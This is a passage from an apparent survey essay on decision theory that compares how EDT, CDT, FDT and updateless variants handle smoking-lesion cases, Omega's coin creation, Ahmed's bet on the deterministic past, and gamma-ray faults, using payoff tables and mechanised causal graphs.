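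Commenters disagreed about whether the creatures are agents. One hesitated to call them agents because an ordinary deterministic agent may act differently after you explain why an option is better, while Omega's creatures will ignore you. The post's author replied that they can be agents if Omega gave them a decision theory that leads to the act it wanted. Both descriptions are possible because Treutlein allows for either a bare rule or a complete decision theory.

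Yudkowsky and Soares would probably not count the first version against FDT. They claim only that FDT seems to do at least as well as its rivals in what they call fair problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what she does in that problem. In the first version, the million depends on the coin. The second version is harder to classify, because the money depends on a simulated choice but Omega chose who would make it. They have no formal definition of fairness that would settle whether it is fair.

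### Which function is she?

Yudkowsky and Soares's model of the smoking lesion, in which the agent can't tell which of two functions she computes, also applies to the coin case. She imagines a different output for the function she is actually using, while the probability of the lesion stays at p. Smoking is then better by p × $1,000, the chance that this function controls her act times the value of smoking.

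Someone created after heads uses function H, and someone created after tails uses function T. If an agent using T imagines changing T's output, the coin stays at 50% and H still one-boxes. One-boxing is worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 + 0.5 × $0 = $500,000, and two-boxing is worth $500,500, so she two-boxes, as Omega intended. But an agent using H who reasoned the same way would also find two-boxing better by $500. Omega needs H to one-box, so H can't be FDT. Every FDT agent was therefore created after tails and leaves with $1,000. The output she imagines gives her no evidence about the coin, although she could be certain it landed tails from the fact that she follows FDT.

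Now suppose she is uncertain which function she is and treats her choice as evidence about it. One-boxing would show that she is H and that the coin landed heads, while two-boxing would show that she is T and that it landed tails. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000, as under EDT. But the same reasoning would lead her to refrain from smoking in the smoking lesion problem, a result FDT was supposed to avoid.

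This is a dilemma for FDT. If the agent holds her function fixed, she ignores evidence that would matter a great deal under EDT. If she uses that evidence, she gives up the feature that distinguishes FDT from EDT in medical cases. Yudkowsky and Soares's definition commits them to the first option, because their agent intervenes on the output instead of conditioning on it.

Under that option, what she believes differs from what she imagines when she chooses. She is certain that the box is full if she one-boxes, yet she evaluates one-boxing as if the chance were 50%. Yudkowsky and Soares treat a mismatch of this kind as a further reason to doubt CDT. In their version of Death in Damascus, Death has perfectly predicted where the man will go, and the man can pay $1 for a truly random coin that would give him a 50% chance of escaping. A CDT agent knows that he is certain to die without the coin,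 but he declines it because the scenarios he uses for choosing already give him at least a 50% chance of escaping.

They could answer that the gap matters only when the outcome depends on the agent's reasoning, as Death's prediction does, and not when the two are merely correlated. This is a good answer for an ordinary lesion. It is less clear for the coin, because Omega might build its choosers by picking a decision theory that recommends the act it wants. Omega could then use FDT only after heads if FDT recommended one-boxing, and only after tails if FDT recommended two-boxing. FDT's output would then affect whether FDT agents exist after heads or after tails, even though it wouldn't affect the coin.

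Yudkowsky and Soares allow for a similar dependence when both boxes are transparent. An FDT agent who sees the million and imagines taking both boxes also imagines that the box would probably have been empty, so her present reasoning would never have guided her body. Treating the coin the same way leads to Nesov's account. If she counts only money that goes to someone running her function, one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $500. If she cares equally about whoever Omega creates, each choice is worth $500,500.

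If Omega instead adds a fixed rule to a human brain, it doesn't need to know what FDT recommends. The rule controls the act whatever theory the person accepts, so FDT's advice changes nothing. But Omega might choose a decision theory by working out what that theory recommends, which a gene doesn't do. In that case, the coin's connection to two-boxing differs from a gene's connection to smoking, though Treutlein saw no difference, and a self-interested FDT agent has a reason to one-box that she lacks in the smoking lesion.

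## A past that fixes the choice

Omega's coin fixes what one chooser will do because Omega arranged it that way. If determinism is true, the past fixes what everyone will do without any such arrangement. Determinism is the view that the laws of nature and the complete state of the world at one time allow only one course of later events. The common cause of a choice is then the whole earlier state of the world, which acts through the agent's desires, her way of weighing them, her decision rule and even her slips.

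Usually this makes no difference to what she should do, because she doesn't care which of many slightly different pasts she had. Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014) describes a bet that gives her a reason to care. Alice must take one of two bets on a proposition, H, that Bob has written on a slip of paper. H is the proposition that the past state of the world was such as to cause her to take Bet 2.

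| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | $10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 | $1 | −$10 |

Alice can't affect the past, so under CDT she uses the same probability p for H in both rows. Bet 1 is worth 11p − 1 and Bet 2 is worth 11p − 10. Bet 1 is better by $9 in each column, so it is better by $9 whatever p is.

Yet if determinism is true, nobody ever wins the $10. If Alice takes Bet 1, the past didn't cause her to take Bet 2, so H is false and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2, H is true and she wins $1. EDT uses only these two outcomes and recommends Bet 2. In *Causal Decision Theory and the Fixity of the Past*, Ahmed concludes that CDT "stands refuted" because it recommends a bet she is certain to lose over one she is certain to win. He had defended EDT in the medical cases by arguing that it agrees with CDT, but here he wants them to disagree.

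Alice needn't be certain of determinism for EDT to recommend Bet 2. Suppose that her confidence in determinism is d whichever bet she takes, and that H is false if determinism is false. Under EDT, Bet 2 is then worth 11d − 10 and Bet 1 is worth −1, so EDT recommends Bet 2 whenever d is above 9/11, or about 82%.

### What the slip has to say

*Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, a commentary on Ahmed's chapter, argues that CDT doesn't recommend Bet 1 in the case as first worded. "The past was such as to cause Alice to take Bet 2" may mean little more than that she will take Bet 2, and not by chance. She can make that false by taking Bet 1. If its truth is under her control in this way, CDT too recommends Bet 2. It also does so if Bob settles the bet by watching which one she takes, because the payoff then depends on her act and not on the past.

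H is outside Alice's control only if the slip describes the ancient world directly, for example by listing every possible physical state of the world 10,000 years ago that would lead to Bet 2 under a specified system of laws. Whether the actual state is on that list doesn't depend causally on anything Alice does now. On this strict reading CDT does favour Bet 1, and the commentary leans towards accepting that. H resembles a prediction in Newcomb's problem. Its truth would be good news, but Alice controls only whether she takes the better bet.

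The parallel is fair, but a two-boxer has to accept more here than in the usual version of Newcomb's problem. Someone who two-boxes against a predictor that is right 99% of the time occasionally gets $1,001,000, whereas if determinism is true, nobody who takes Bet 1 ever wins.

### Why self-knowledge doesn't help

The tickle defence looks for something Alice could learn about herself that would screen off her act from the common cause. Call it K. It would have to satisfy

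P(H | K and Bet 1) = P(H | K and Bet 2).

If she is certain of determinism, the left side is 0 and the right side is 1 for any K that leaves both bets possible. Her desires, her decision rule and the way she weighs reasons may help her predict her choice, but none can make the two sides equal. If K rules out one of the bets, one side is undefined. She has then learned what she will do, and EDT no longer gives a value to the other bet, an objection that *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* raised in the smoking case.

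When a lesion distorted how an agent weighed reasons, EDT's advice changed once she was about 99.7% sure how she weighed them. But even if Alice is 99.9999% sure that she will take Bet 1, the bets are still worth −1 and 1 under EDT. Demski's appeal to random slips fails too, because in a deterministic world the past also causes the slips, so H is still true if Alice takes Bet 2 by accident.

The correlation between H and Bet 2 follows from the content of H, so it also cannot weaken when we look more closely at people like her. A gene's correlation with smoking can weaken in this way, because researchers find it by counting people, and some carriers refrain.

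Joyce's version of CDT, in which Alice takes account of what her own inclination shows, still leads her to the losing bet. If she expects to take Bet 1, she thinks H is false, so Bet 1 costs her $1 and Bet 2 would cost $10. If she expects to take Bet 2, she thinks H is true and would prefer the $10 from Bet 1. Bet 1 is therefore the only ratifiable act. In the murder lesion case, by contrast, Mary's deliberation turned her away from shooting.

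### Is there a decision to make?

Some philosophers deny that Alice has a decision to make. In *Causal decision theory and determinism*, Pruss (2010) imagines Fred, who knows everything causally upstream of your choice. If determinism holds, Fred already knows what you will do, and it makes no sense to ask which choice would be better news to him. For Pruss, deciding means estimating how good each act is, and one of the two values is undefined. An agent who is sure of determinism therefore can't consistently deliberate.

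Sobel argued in 1988 that such an agent can't consistently think that both acts are open to her. In *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, Sandgren and Williamson (2020) object that, if he were right, nobody convinced of determinism could think she had a choice, even about whether to carry an umbrella. Joyce gives a narrower version of Sobel's argument in his 2016 review of Ahmed's book. He counts whether to carry an umbrella as a genuine decision because we can describe it using states, like rain and no rain, that leave the act open. But Alice's payoffs depend on the facts that fix her act, so on his view she can only try to find out what she will do.

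Sandgren and Williamson don't see why caring about those facts should remove the choice. In one of their examples, two possible pasts lead to option A, which loses 100 in one and gains 200 in the other. A third leads to option B, which gains 100. Barbara is practically certain of the past in which A loses 100, and Ian of the one in which A gains 200. Surely Barbara should take B and Ian should take A, but if neither has a real decision, we have no advice for them.

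This reply seems good. The case resembles the dispute over whether Omega's creatures choose anything, but Alice's is easier because nothing overrides her deliberation and the past acts through it.

When determinism is uncertain, Joyce advises comparing the acts on the assumption that the past leaves both of them open. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, gives an example of where this could lead. Suppose a bet on determinism pays $1,000,000 if determinism is true and nothing if it is false, while a bet against it loses $1,000,000 if determinism is true and wins $1 if it is false. Someone who compares the bets on the assumption that determinism is false will bet against it to win $1, even if she is nearly certain that it is true.

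### Leaving out what the laws forbid

Sandgren and Williamson try to keep CDT and have Alice take Bet 2. In their Selective Causal Decision Theory, an agent first removes any combination of act and state that she knows would break the laws of nature. For each act, she then rescales the probabilities of the remaining states so that they add up to 1, and calculates as CDT does. Alice can't lawfully take Bet 1 if H is true, or Bet 2 if H is false. That leaves one outcome for each bet, −$1 and $1, so she takes Bet 2. (In their own version Bet 2 pays $2.)

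They deny that this is EDT under another name. Alice sets aside the $10 because trying to win it would be futile, not because taking Bet 1 would be bad news. In Newcomb's problem, an ordinary determinist knows that some combinations of prediction and act would break the laws, but she doesn't know which ones, so she excludes none of them and takes both boxes. In *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, Solomon doubts that the theory can recommend two-boxing in every version of the problem.

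Sandgren and Williamson leave open how sure Alice must be that an outcome would break the laws before she removes it. They consider a case in which she is 99% confident that H would lead to Bet 2, and equally confident that its falsity would lead to Bet 1. If she may remove only outcomes that she is certain are unlawful, she keeps all four and takes Bet 1. If high confidence is enough, she takes Bet 2. If she should instead remove whatever she knows to be unlawful, the answer depends on what she knows. They say they have no firm intuitions about the case.

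Kment objects with a variant in which a coin tossed yesterday had a 60% chance of landing tails. The first bet wins $1 if H is true or the coin landed heads. The second wins $1 if H is true and the coin landed tails. Each bet can lawfully win or lose, so he argues that Selective CDT still favours the first, as CDT does. But a person who takes the first bet can't be in a world where H is true, so she wins only if the coin landed heads, which had a 40% chance. A person who takes the second wins if it landed tails, which had a 60% chance.

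### A theory that switches between EDT and CDT

Kment's own proposal is that an agent should hold fixed the facts her decision doesn't affect, including the past and the laws, whatever they are. She should then evaluate each act on the assumption that it is compatible with those facts. Her calculation gives the same result as EDT if she is certain that such facts determine her act, and the same result as CDT if she is certain that they don't. If she is unsure, the value of each act is a weighted average of its values under EDT and CDT.

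Alice is certain of determinism in his version, so she takes Bet 2. Suppose instead that she is less sure, and thinks that if the past does fix her act, it is equally likely to have fixed either bet. Kment's theory then recommends Bet 2 once her confidence in determinism passes 90%, compared with 82% for EDT.

The theory has an odd consequence in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time and the agent thinks the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty. If she is certain that the past gives one of her acts a 99.99% chance without fixing it, one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. If she becomes certain that the past does fix her act, the values change to $990,000 and $11,000. Kment replies that this change is less surprising once we accept that she should evaluate each act on the assumption that it is possible. If she believes that only one act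 is possible, assuming that one-boxing is possible means assuming that she will one-box.

Kment's theory has a worse consequence in the original smoking lesion case. Suppose the agent can't use the tickle defence and is certain that the past fixes whether she smokes. The theory then recommends refraining, as EDT does. On this theory, she should give up a harmless pleasure because she has become convinced of determinism, even though the lesion's effects haven't changed. That is a serious drawback to accept for the right answer about Alice's bet. Selective CDT avoids it because the agent doesn't know which combinations of lesion and act are unlawful.

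### Changing the past or changing the laws

*Decision-making under determinism* describes a problem behind all these proposals. Under CDT, an agent should hold the past and the laws fixed, since she can't affect either. But together they entail what she will do, so she can't hold both fixed and still imagine doing something else. McNamara explains in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* that the standard theory of counterfactuals implies that if she had chosen differently, either the distant past would have been different or something would have broken the laws.

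On David Lewis's view, when we imagine a different act, we keep the past almost unchanged and allow a small "miracle", a break in the actual laws, just before the act. CDT then recommends Bet 1, because Alice imagines taking it with H still true. Cian Dorr instead keeps the laws and lets the past differ, in which case Alice takes Bet 2. *Counterfactual Decision Theory* argues that an agent should ask what would happen if she acted, even where her act wouldn't cause it. *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)* objects that H would be true if Alice took Bet 2, but not because she took it, so it's unclear why she should count H in the bet's favour. Kment adds that this version of CDT again picks the losing side in a similar bet, which depends on what the laws are and takes yesterday's actual state as given.

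Ahmed's second case makes Lewis's choice look worse. You have strong evidence for a deterministic system of laws, and you must either affirm it by raising your hand or deny it by lowering your hand. You want only to say something true, so you should obviously affirm it. But suppose affirming it would be true. Then the past and these laws lead you to raise your hand. If you had lowered it after the same past, the laws would have been different, and your denial would have been true. So on Lewis's account, denying the laws is never worse than affirming them, however strong your evidence. The commentary that would accept Bet 1 agrees with Ahmed here and treats this case as the real challenge to CDT.

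Williamson and Sandgren suggest two repairs in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*. One lets an agent consider impossible worlds where the past and the laws stay the same but she acts differently. The other changes how we describe the problem. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, also gives an account of counterfactuals in which neither the laws nor the initial conditions would have been different.

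In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Adam Elga argues that no repair of this general kind can do everything its supporters want. As Fusco (2024) presents the dilemma in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, no single way of supposing that one acts can both give the right answer in a problem about the laws and recommend two-boxing in a Newcomb problem whose payoffs depend on those laws. Fusco responds by denying that a causal decision theorist must suppose her acts in the same counterfactual way, starting from the same beliefs, in both problems.

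### What FDT advises

By its definition, FDT recommends Bet 2. Alice's decision function is one of the steps through which the past leads to her bet. On the loose reading, H is the proposition that the past leads, through this function, to Bet 2. If she imagines that the function outputs Bet 2, she must also imagine that H is true and that she gets $1. If she imagines that it outputs Bet 1, she must imagine that H is false and that she loses $1.

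She can reach this answer without imagining a different past. A program can determine what it prints without determining its own code, and H is about what the past leads to. *Notes on can you control the past* draws a related distinction between a person, who can't control the past, and her decision procedure, which controls what comes after each place it is run. Nothing was running Alice's procedure 10,000 years ago, but H still depends on the procedure's output if the path from then to now passes through it.

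The strict reading is harder, because H is then a fixed list of ancient states, and FDT's recommendation depends on how the right states got onto it. If someone worked out which states lead to Bet 2, they had to work out what Alice's function would return. The list then depends on her function just as a predictor's forecast does, and FDT again recommends Bet 2. If the list is correct only by luck, and Alice somehow knows that it is correct, nothing obvious connects it to her function. An FDT agent who keeps the list and the ancient state fixed will take Bet 1. She could instead assume that if her function returned a different output, a correct list would contain different states. FDT as it stands doesn't settle which assumption is right.

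Alice has no observations to disregard, so updateless EDT recommends the same choice as EDT, and a causal version of UDT recommends Bet 1 on the strict reading.

Determinism alone doesn't make FDT agree with EDT. A smoker who follows FDT will still smoke even if she is certain that the past fixed her choice, because whether she gets cancer doesn't depend on what her decision function returns. In Alice's case, no one chose the common cause in the way that Omega chose which gene to read. Alice's payoff depends on her decision function only because the slip is about what the past causes her to do.

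The result of Yudkowsky's contract test depends on the time H concerns. In Kment's version, H concerns the state of the world at noon yesterday. If someone had offered Alice a contract yesterday morning binding her to take Bet 2, signing it would have affected the state at noon. She would therefore have signed even as a CDT agent, and won $1 instead of losing $1. If H concerns a time before she was born, no contract can be offered early enough to affect that state. She then turns down every contract for Bet 2, takes Bet 1, and loses $1.

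## The cases compared: what changes as the cause moves deeper into the decision

The past reaches Alice's bet through everything that goes into her decision. The other common causes each act on one part of a decision, so a single causal graph can cover all the cases:

urge, utility function → weighing of reasons → decision → act → payoff

decision rule → decision

The common cause has one arrow to the payoff and another to whatever it directly affects in the agent. In the ordinary smoking lesion case, the second arrow ends at the urge. For Demski's robots, it ends at the utility function. When a coin decides which chooser Omega creates, the coin's second arrow ends at the decision rule. A fault in the output has an arrow straight to the act. The murder lesion needs no special kind of arrow, because a graph shows only that the lesion and the shot both affect Mary's payoff, and a payoff table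 is needed to show that the lesion spoils the shot.

In some cases, the causal diagram needs an extra arrow from the agent's decision function to the payoff that bypasses her act. It needs one when Omega simulates her, or when someone searches for whichever gene two-boxers happen to share. FDT's advice depends on whether this arrow exists, EDT's depends on whether she can observe the part of her decision where the cause acts, and plain CDT's depends on neither.

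### Faults in the output

In the comments on *Did EDT get it right all along?*, Treutlein discusses an example by Nate Soares in which an agent chooses between a red box and a green box, and taking the green one is a sign that gamma rays have hit the agent. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, by Soares and Benja Fallenstein, gives a similar example in which an agent is almost certain to take the worse of two acts and will take the better one only if cosmic rays hit it. If it takes the better act, it would pay a large sum to have itself reset, so EDT may recommend the worse act, such as taking $1 instead of $100.

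Suppose that the green box is worth 10 and the red box 1, and that a ray hits one agent in a thousand, reverses its choice, and does damage worth 100.

| What the agent expects to take | EDT value of green | EDT value of red |
|---|---|---|
| Red | −90 | 1 |
| Green | 10 | −99 |

Under EDT, the agent should take whichever box it already expects to take. A CDT agent puts the chance of a ray at 0.001 for both acts, so it values green at 9.9 and red at 0.9.

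Soares and Fallenstein raise the case because rare accidents are one way to let EDT assign a value to acts that a predictable agent never chooses. But accidents supply the wrong probabilities, because those probabilities reflect what could actually lead the agent to take the green box, while the agent wants to know what would happen if it did.

The advice depends on whether the ray affects the agent's decision or only how it is carried out. If the ray strikes after the agent has decided, Ahmed's answer to slips applies, and EDT recommends deciding on green. Treutlein, however, says that without further facts he has to assume that agents who would choose green don't exist in worlds without gamma rays. On that assumption, the ray affects the decision itself, so the decision is evidence of the ray. A version of UDT that considers where its program runs would then take the red box, and so would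 updateless EDT.

In Demski's cosmic ray case, an agent has a reason to keep the evidence its own decision provides, since a machine about to do something bizarre can infer that it is damaged and shut down. The bizarre act then fails the ratifiability test, because a machine that had decided on it would prefer to shut down. Demski leaves open whether failing the test would make the act any rarer after a ray has struck. It might not, since the ray could also have damaged the part that applies the test.

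### Giving the policy a node of its own

Ordinary causal graphs have one node for the decision, which makes it hard to show whether a cause acts before it or on it. Matt MacDermott, Tom Everitt and Francesco Belardinelli use a richer kind of graph in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*. Every variable gets an extra parent, its mechanism, which fixes how the variable responds to its other causes. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's policy. (They also call it her decision rule, but it covers more than the procedure that turns beliefs and desires into a choice. It is the whole mapping from what she observes to what she does, so her utility function and her way of weighing reasons help to determine it too.)

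With U for utility, D for the decision and "do" for an outside intervention, the theories calculate these quantities:

EDT: E(U | D, observations)

CDT: E(U | do(D), observations)

Updateless EDT: E(U | policy)

Updateless CDT: E(U | do(policy))

FDT uses the same formula as updateless CDT, but its graph also has arrows for logical dependence, such as one from a program to the result of simulating it.

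MacDermott and his colleagues work through Newcomb's problem, its transparent version and the prisoner's dilemma between twins. Their formulas also apply to lesions. The next table shows whether the probability of the hidden cause differs between the agent's options, assuming that only the act connects her policy to the payoff.

| Where the cause's arrow ends | EDT | CDT | Updateless EDT | Updateless CDT and FDT |
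|---|---|---|---|---|
| An urge she observes | No | No | No | No |
| Her policy | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Her act, after the policy has done its work | Yes | No | No | No |

In the first row, an EDT agent conditions on the urge, which screens off the lesion. An updateless EDT agent disregards the urge, but the lesion doesn't influence her policy, so her choice of policy is no evidence about the lesion. In the last row, an EDT agent's act gives her evidence about the ray. Under updateless EDT, she conditions on her policy, which the ray doesn't affect, so she takes the green box. Ahmed's reply about trying has the same effect, because it has her consider something the ray can't affect instead of the act.

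Updateless EDT and FDT disagree only in the middle row. MacDermott and colleagues think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, because the two seem to disagree only in problems that philosophers doubt are well defined, such as the smoking lesion. They add that Wei Dai meant his UDT to be evidential, but that it seems to disagree with updateless EDT about smoking. But the middle row includes Demski's robots, the lesion that distorts weighing, and Omega's coin, and at least Demski's robots are well defined.

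*Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) develops these graphs for situations with several agents. An arrow runs from another variable's mechanism to a policy whenever the agent's best policy depends on that mechanism. "Rationality relations" describe how each agent picks her policy, for example by choosing a best response to the other agents' policies.

The robots fit this scheme well, since the factory sets the utility function, which has a mechanism node, and the utility function shapes the policy. A lesion that acts on the weighing of reasons or on the decision rule fits badly, because it would have to change the rationality relation, which is an assumption about the graph and not a node in it. If every agent picks a best response, the problem already determines each agent's policy, apart from ties, and the lesion has nothing left to influence. This is Demski's objection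 that the smoking lesion is ill-posed, in graph terms. To include such a lesion, the graph needs another node for how the agent selects policies. Sjölander's model of the smoking case has such a variable, which represents the decision theory the agent follows.

### The verdicts side by side

In the table, † marks a verdict derived from a theory's definition, and ? marks one that writers dispute. "Depends" means the case leaves open details that would determine the advice. "Ratifiable CDT" is CDT restricted to ratifiable acts. The last column gives the verdict of updateless EDT first and updateless CDT second.

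| Case | Cause acts on | EDT | CDT | Ratifiable CDT | FDT | UDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking lesion, urge known | Urge | Smoke | Smoke | Smoke | Smoke | Smoke† / smoke† |
| Demski's smoke-lovers | Utility function | Either | Smoke | Smoke | Smoke† | Either / smoke |
| Smoke-lovers, reversed payoffs | Utility function | Smoke? | Refrain | Either | Depends† | Smoke? / smoke† |
| Lesion that biases weighing | Weighing | Refrain? | Smoke | Smoke† | Smoke† | Refrain† / smoke† |
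| Murder lesion | Left open | Refrain | Shoot, or either? | Neither | Depends | Refrain† / shoot† |
| Two-boxing gene | Left open | One-box | Two-box | Two-box† | Depends? | Depends? / two-box† |
| Coin Flip Creation | Decision rule | One-box | Two-box | Two-box† | Two-box? | One-box† / two-box† |
| The same with a simulation | Decision rule | One-box | Two-box† | Two-box† | One-box† | One-box† / one-box† |
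| Gamma ray | Act | Red? | Green | Green† | Green† | Green? / green† |
| Alice's bet on the past | Everything | Bet 2 | Bet 1? | Bet 1† | Bet 2† | Bet 2† / Bet 1† |

EDT agrees fully with CDT only in the first row, where the agent can observe what the cause has done to her. Restricting CDT to ratifiable acts changes its advice only for the murder lesion and the reversed payoffs, because in the other rows the same act is better whatever the common cause has done. FDT clearly differs from CDT when Omega runs a simulation and when Alice bets on the past, because in those cases something other than the act depends on the output of the agent's decision function.

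The depth of the cause therefore matters much less than it first seems. Moving the cause from the utility function to the weighing or the decision rule doesn't change CDT's advice, and it changes EDT's advice only by making the cause harder to observe.

### Two towns with the same statistics

We can test whether each theory is coherent over the whole range of cases, even though the table doesn't show which column is right. One test is whether the theory gives the same advice wherever the correlations and payoffs are the same.

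Imagine two towns with the usual payoffs, in which 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers have a lesion that causes cancer. In the first town, the lesion occurs naturally and makes people more likely to smoke. In the second, the lesion has no effect on smoking, but a malicious doctor predicts who will smoke by studying how people reason, and gives the lesion to those she expects to smoke. Half the people in each town have the lesion, and a resident knows nothing about herself that would screen off her choice from the lesion.

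| | First town: lesion causes smoking | Second town: doctor predicts smoking |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | Refrain (−20 against −70) | Refrain (−20 against −70) |
| CDT | Smoke (−40 against −50) | Smoke (−40 against −50) |
| FDT | Smoke (−40 against −50) | Refrain (−20 against −70) |

FDT fails the test here, and it fails in the same way when Omega adds a simulation to its coin toss, as Treutlein objected.

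A defender of FDT replies that how a correlation arises matters. The doctor's decision to give someone the lesion depends on how that person reasons, whereas a naturally occurring lesion doesn't. Someone in the second town could protect herself by binding herself not to smoke before the doctor made her prediction, but in the first town this would gain her nothing. Causal decision theorists can hardly object to this principle, since CDT would recommend not smoking in a third town with the same statistics where smoking itself produced the lesion. EDT passes the test in all three towns only because it uses nothing but the statistics.

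The reply is convincing for the towns. It is less convincing for Omega's coin, because Omega's guarantee rules out binding oneself in this way.

*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* gives a more formal argument for EDT. It says that if an agent's expectations about what would happen under an act differ from her expectations conditional on the act, someone can offer her a Dutch book, a set of bets that she accepts and is sure to lose on overall. It concludes that EDT's way of imagining acts is correct, but concedes that EDT agents do "silly things" in the Troll Bridge problem, where an agent refuses to cross a safe bridge.

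### Small changes that reverse the advice

Any theory will change its advice when the payoffs are close and the probabilities shift a little. A reversal is suspicious when we can't use the theory to identify a change that ought to matter.

FDT does better here than one might expect. Suppose a resident doesn't know which town she lives in and gives probability r to the one with the doctor. Smoking is better by 10 in the first town and worse by 50 in the second, so under FDT its advantage is

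10(1 − r) − 50r = 10 − 60r.

She should smoke if r is below 1/6 and refrain if it is above. There is no sudden jump, only an ordinary threshold.

Other FDT reversals are harder to explain. Paul's decision about the button depends on how psychopathy works, and Alice's depends on where the list of ancient states came from. FDT's defenders can say that the stories leave out a fact that matters. That is a fair reply in Paul's case, since we could learn more about psychopathy. But if Alice's list is right only by luck, FDT doesn't determine which fact matters.

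EDT's advice about the lesion that distorts weighing changed when the agent's confidence about how she weighs reasons rose from 99% to 99.9%. EDT's defender can give a good explanation: her act was evidence about the lesion at the lower confidence, but hardly any at the higher. The gamma ray case is more awkward for EDT because the ray affects two agents in the same way, yet EDT recommends green to one and red to the other only because they expected to do different things. Treating the decision, rather than the act, as the option removes this difference in recommendations, but not if the ray strikes a moment earlier and changes the decision itself.

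CDT has a similar problem, because its users must choose where to intervene. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an accurate description of an agent contains transistors or neurons and no single node called "the act". The choice can change the result. Suppose the murder lesion steadies people's nerve and 20% of people have it. Under CDT, pulling the trigger is then worth 2, but deciding to pull it is worth −4. A causal decision theorist can answer that Mary's options are the things she can settle directly, so −4 is the relevant figure. That seems right, though it requires her to know where her control ends.

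Under UDT, the agent's starting point has a similar effect. A smoke-loving robot that uses updateless EDT finds smoking and refraining equally good, whereas the engineer who programs the whole production line prefers to let smoke-lovers smoke. One could require everyone to choose from the engineer's standpoint, but defenders of UDT would then have to explain why a robot should rank policies by anything other than its own utility function.

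Theories that combine EDT and CDT are especially vulnerable to this test. Kment's theory can switch from two-boxing to one-boxing when an act that the past makes almost inevitable becomes fully inevitable. *Egan and Agents* proposes a modified EDT for Mary's case. The agent holds fixed, as a hypothesis, a feature that affects how good the outcomes are and is correlated with her acts but causally independent of them. In Newcomb cases, this shows that EDT would mislead her.

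One way to apply the test is to overrule EDT only when one act is better on every hypothesis. Smoking is better with or without the lesion, so the agent smokes. Shooting is better on one hypothesis and refraining on the other, so Mary follows EDT and refrains. A smoke-lover with reversed payoffs smokes, for the same reason. These verdicts are attractive, but Alice still takes Bet 1.

Suppose instead that people without the lesion slightly dislike smoking, so that it is worth −0.1 to them rather than 10. Smoking is no longer better on both hypotheses, so the rule now follows EDT and recommends refraining, which has an expected utility of −20 against about −72 for smoking. An ordinary CDT agent still smokes, since CDT values smoking at about −45 and refraining at −50. If smoking had been worth +0.1 to non-carriers, the rule would have recommended it to everyone. A change of 0.2 in one payoff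 therefore reverses the advice, even though about 50 units are at stake under EDT. A defender could say that an act which is better in every case deserves special protection, but it is hard to see why that protection should vanish completely when the act falls short by 0.1.

### Advice for someone unsure of her own rule

A lesion can act on parts of a decision that the agent can't inspect, so a theory meant to cover all these cases should be usable by someone who doesn't know how she decides.

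MacDermott and colleagues describe the evidence an agent would need to apply each theory. For EDT, she can watch similar agents face the same problem and record what they observed, what they did and how they fared. For CDT, she needs something like a randomised trial, run by an outsider whose assignments no predictor could foresee. Updateless CDT requires a trial that assigns whole policies at random. They say nobody can yet specify, even in principle, an experiment that would supply the information FDT needs, because there is no formal theory of logical causation.

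An agent who is unsure which rule she follows is also unsure which agents are similar to her. This makes EDT harder to use, though it looks like the easiest theory to apply. Suppose half of all people have the lesion. Of those who do, 80% follow CDT and smoke, and 20% follow EDT and refrain. Among people without the lesion, these proportions are reversed. An agent who doesn't know which rule she follows has an 80% chance of having the lesion if she smokes and a 20% chance if she refrains, so EDT recommends refraining.

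Now someone tells her that she follows EDT. Her chance of having the lesion becomes 0.2 whatever she does, provided that any exceptions are unrelated to the lesion. Smoking is then worth −10 and refraining −20, so EDT recommends smoking. As with the steady weigher, learning that she belongs to the group that refrains gives her a reason to smoke. An evidentialist can reply that she has received new evidence, and that EDT gives good advice on the evidence she has at each stage. This reply is consistent, but it means that she misses a harmless pleasure because she doesn't know which rule she follows.

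A CDT agent doesn't need to know her rule in this case, because smoking is better whether or not she has the lesion. CDT loses this advantage when the best act depends on the common cause, as it does for Mary and for the smoke-lover with reversed payoffs. Restricting CDT to ratifiable acts gives neither of them a definite answer.

FDT faces the same dilemma as it did with Omega's coin, which is whether the agent should treat her choice as evidence about which function she computes. Defenders can reply that FDT specifies what an ideal reasoner would do, and that someone with a lesion that distorts their reasoning isn't running FDT. A commenter on *chocolate ice cream after all* made a similar point about a gene that dooms its carriers to one choice. He said he didn't know how to do decision theory for an agent with "a corrupted thinking process".

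This defends FDT against the charge of giving bad advice, but it leaves many people with no advice. UDT has the same difficulty when it relies on logical dependence. Updateless EDT avoids the part of the difficulty that comes from logical dependence, but an agent who uses it must still know how her policy is correlated with the lesion.

### What verdicts on cases can show

One could compare the theories by counting the attractive verdicts in each column of the table. Vassend (2022) observes that most of the debate between EDT and CDT has been about whether each theory gets the "right verdict" in various scenarios. Kment, for instance, motivates his theory by saying that a new account is needed to get all the cases right.

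In *How to not do decision theory backwards*, published in March 2026, DiGiovanni argues that this method of judging theories by their verdicts is backwards. To judge that one should smoke, he says, is only to claim that there are decisive reasons for smoking. Those reasons have to justify the judgement, and a strong feeling that one should smoke can't replace them. He compares the method to a gambler who finds it obvious that he should play an unfamiliar dice game, and so assigns whatever probabilities make the game worth playing. His examples of philosophers and forum writers who use the method include Demski on the smoking robots and Treutlein on Omega's coin.

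DiGiovanni shares the common intuitions in favour of smoking and of cooperating with one's copy in a prisoner's dilemma. He traces the first to the principle that choosing isn't about "managing the news", or acting to get evidence of good outcomes, and the second to the logical guarantee that the copy will do the same. But relying on that guarantee also sounds like managing the news. FDT removes the tension by having the agent identify with her algorithm. DiGiovanni doesn't object to independent arguments for that view of the self, but he thinks many supporters adopt it because it gives the verdicts they want.

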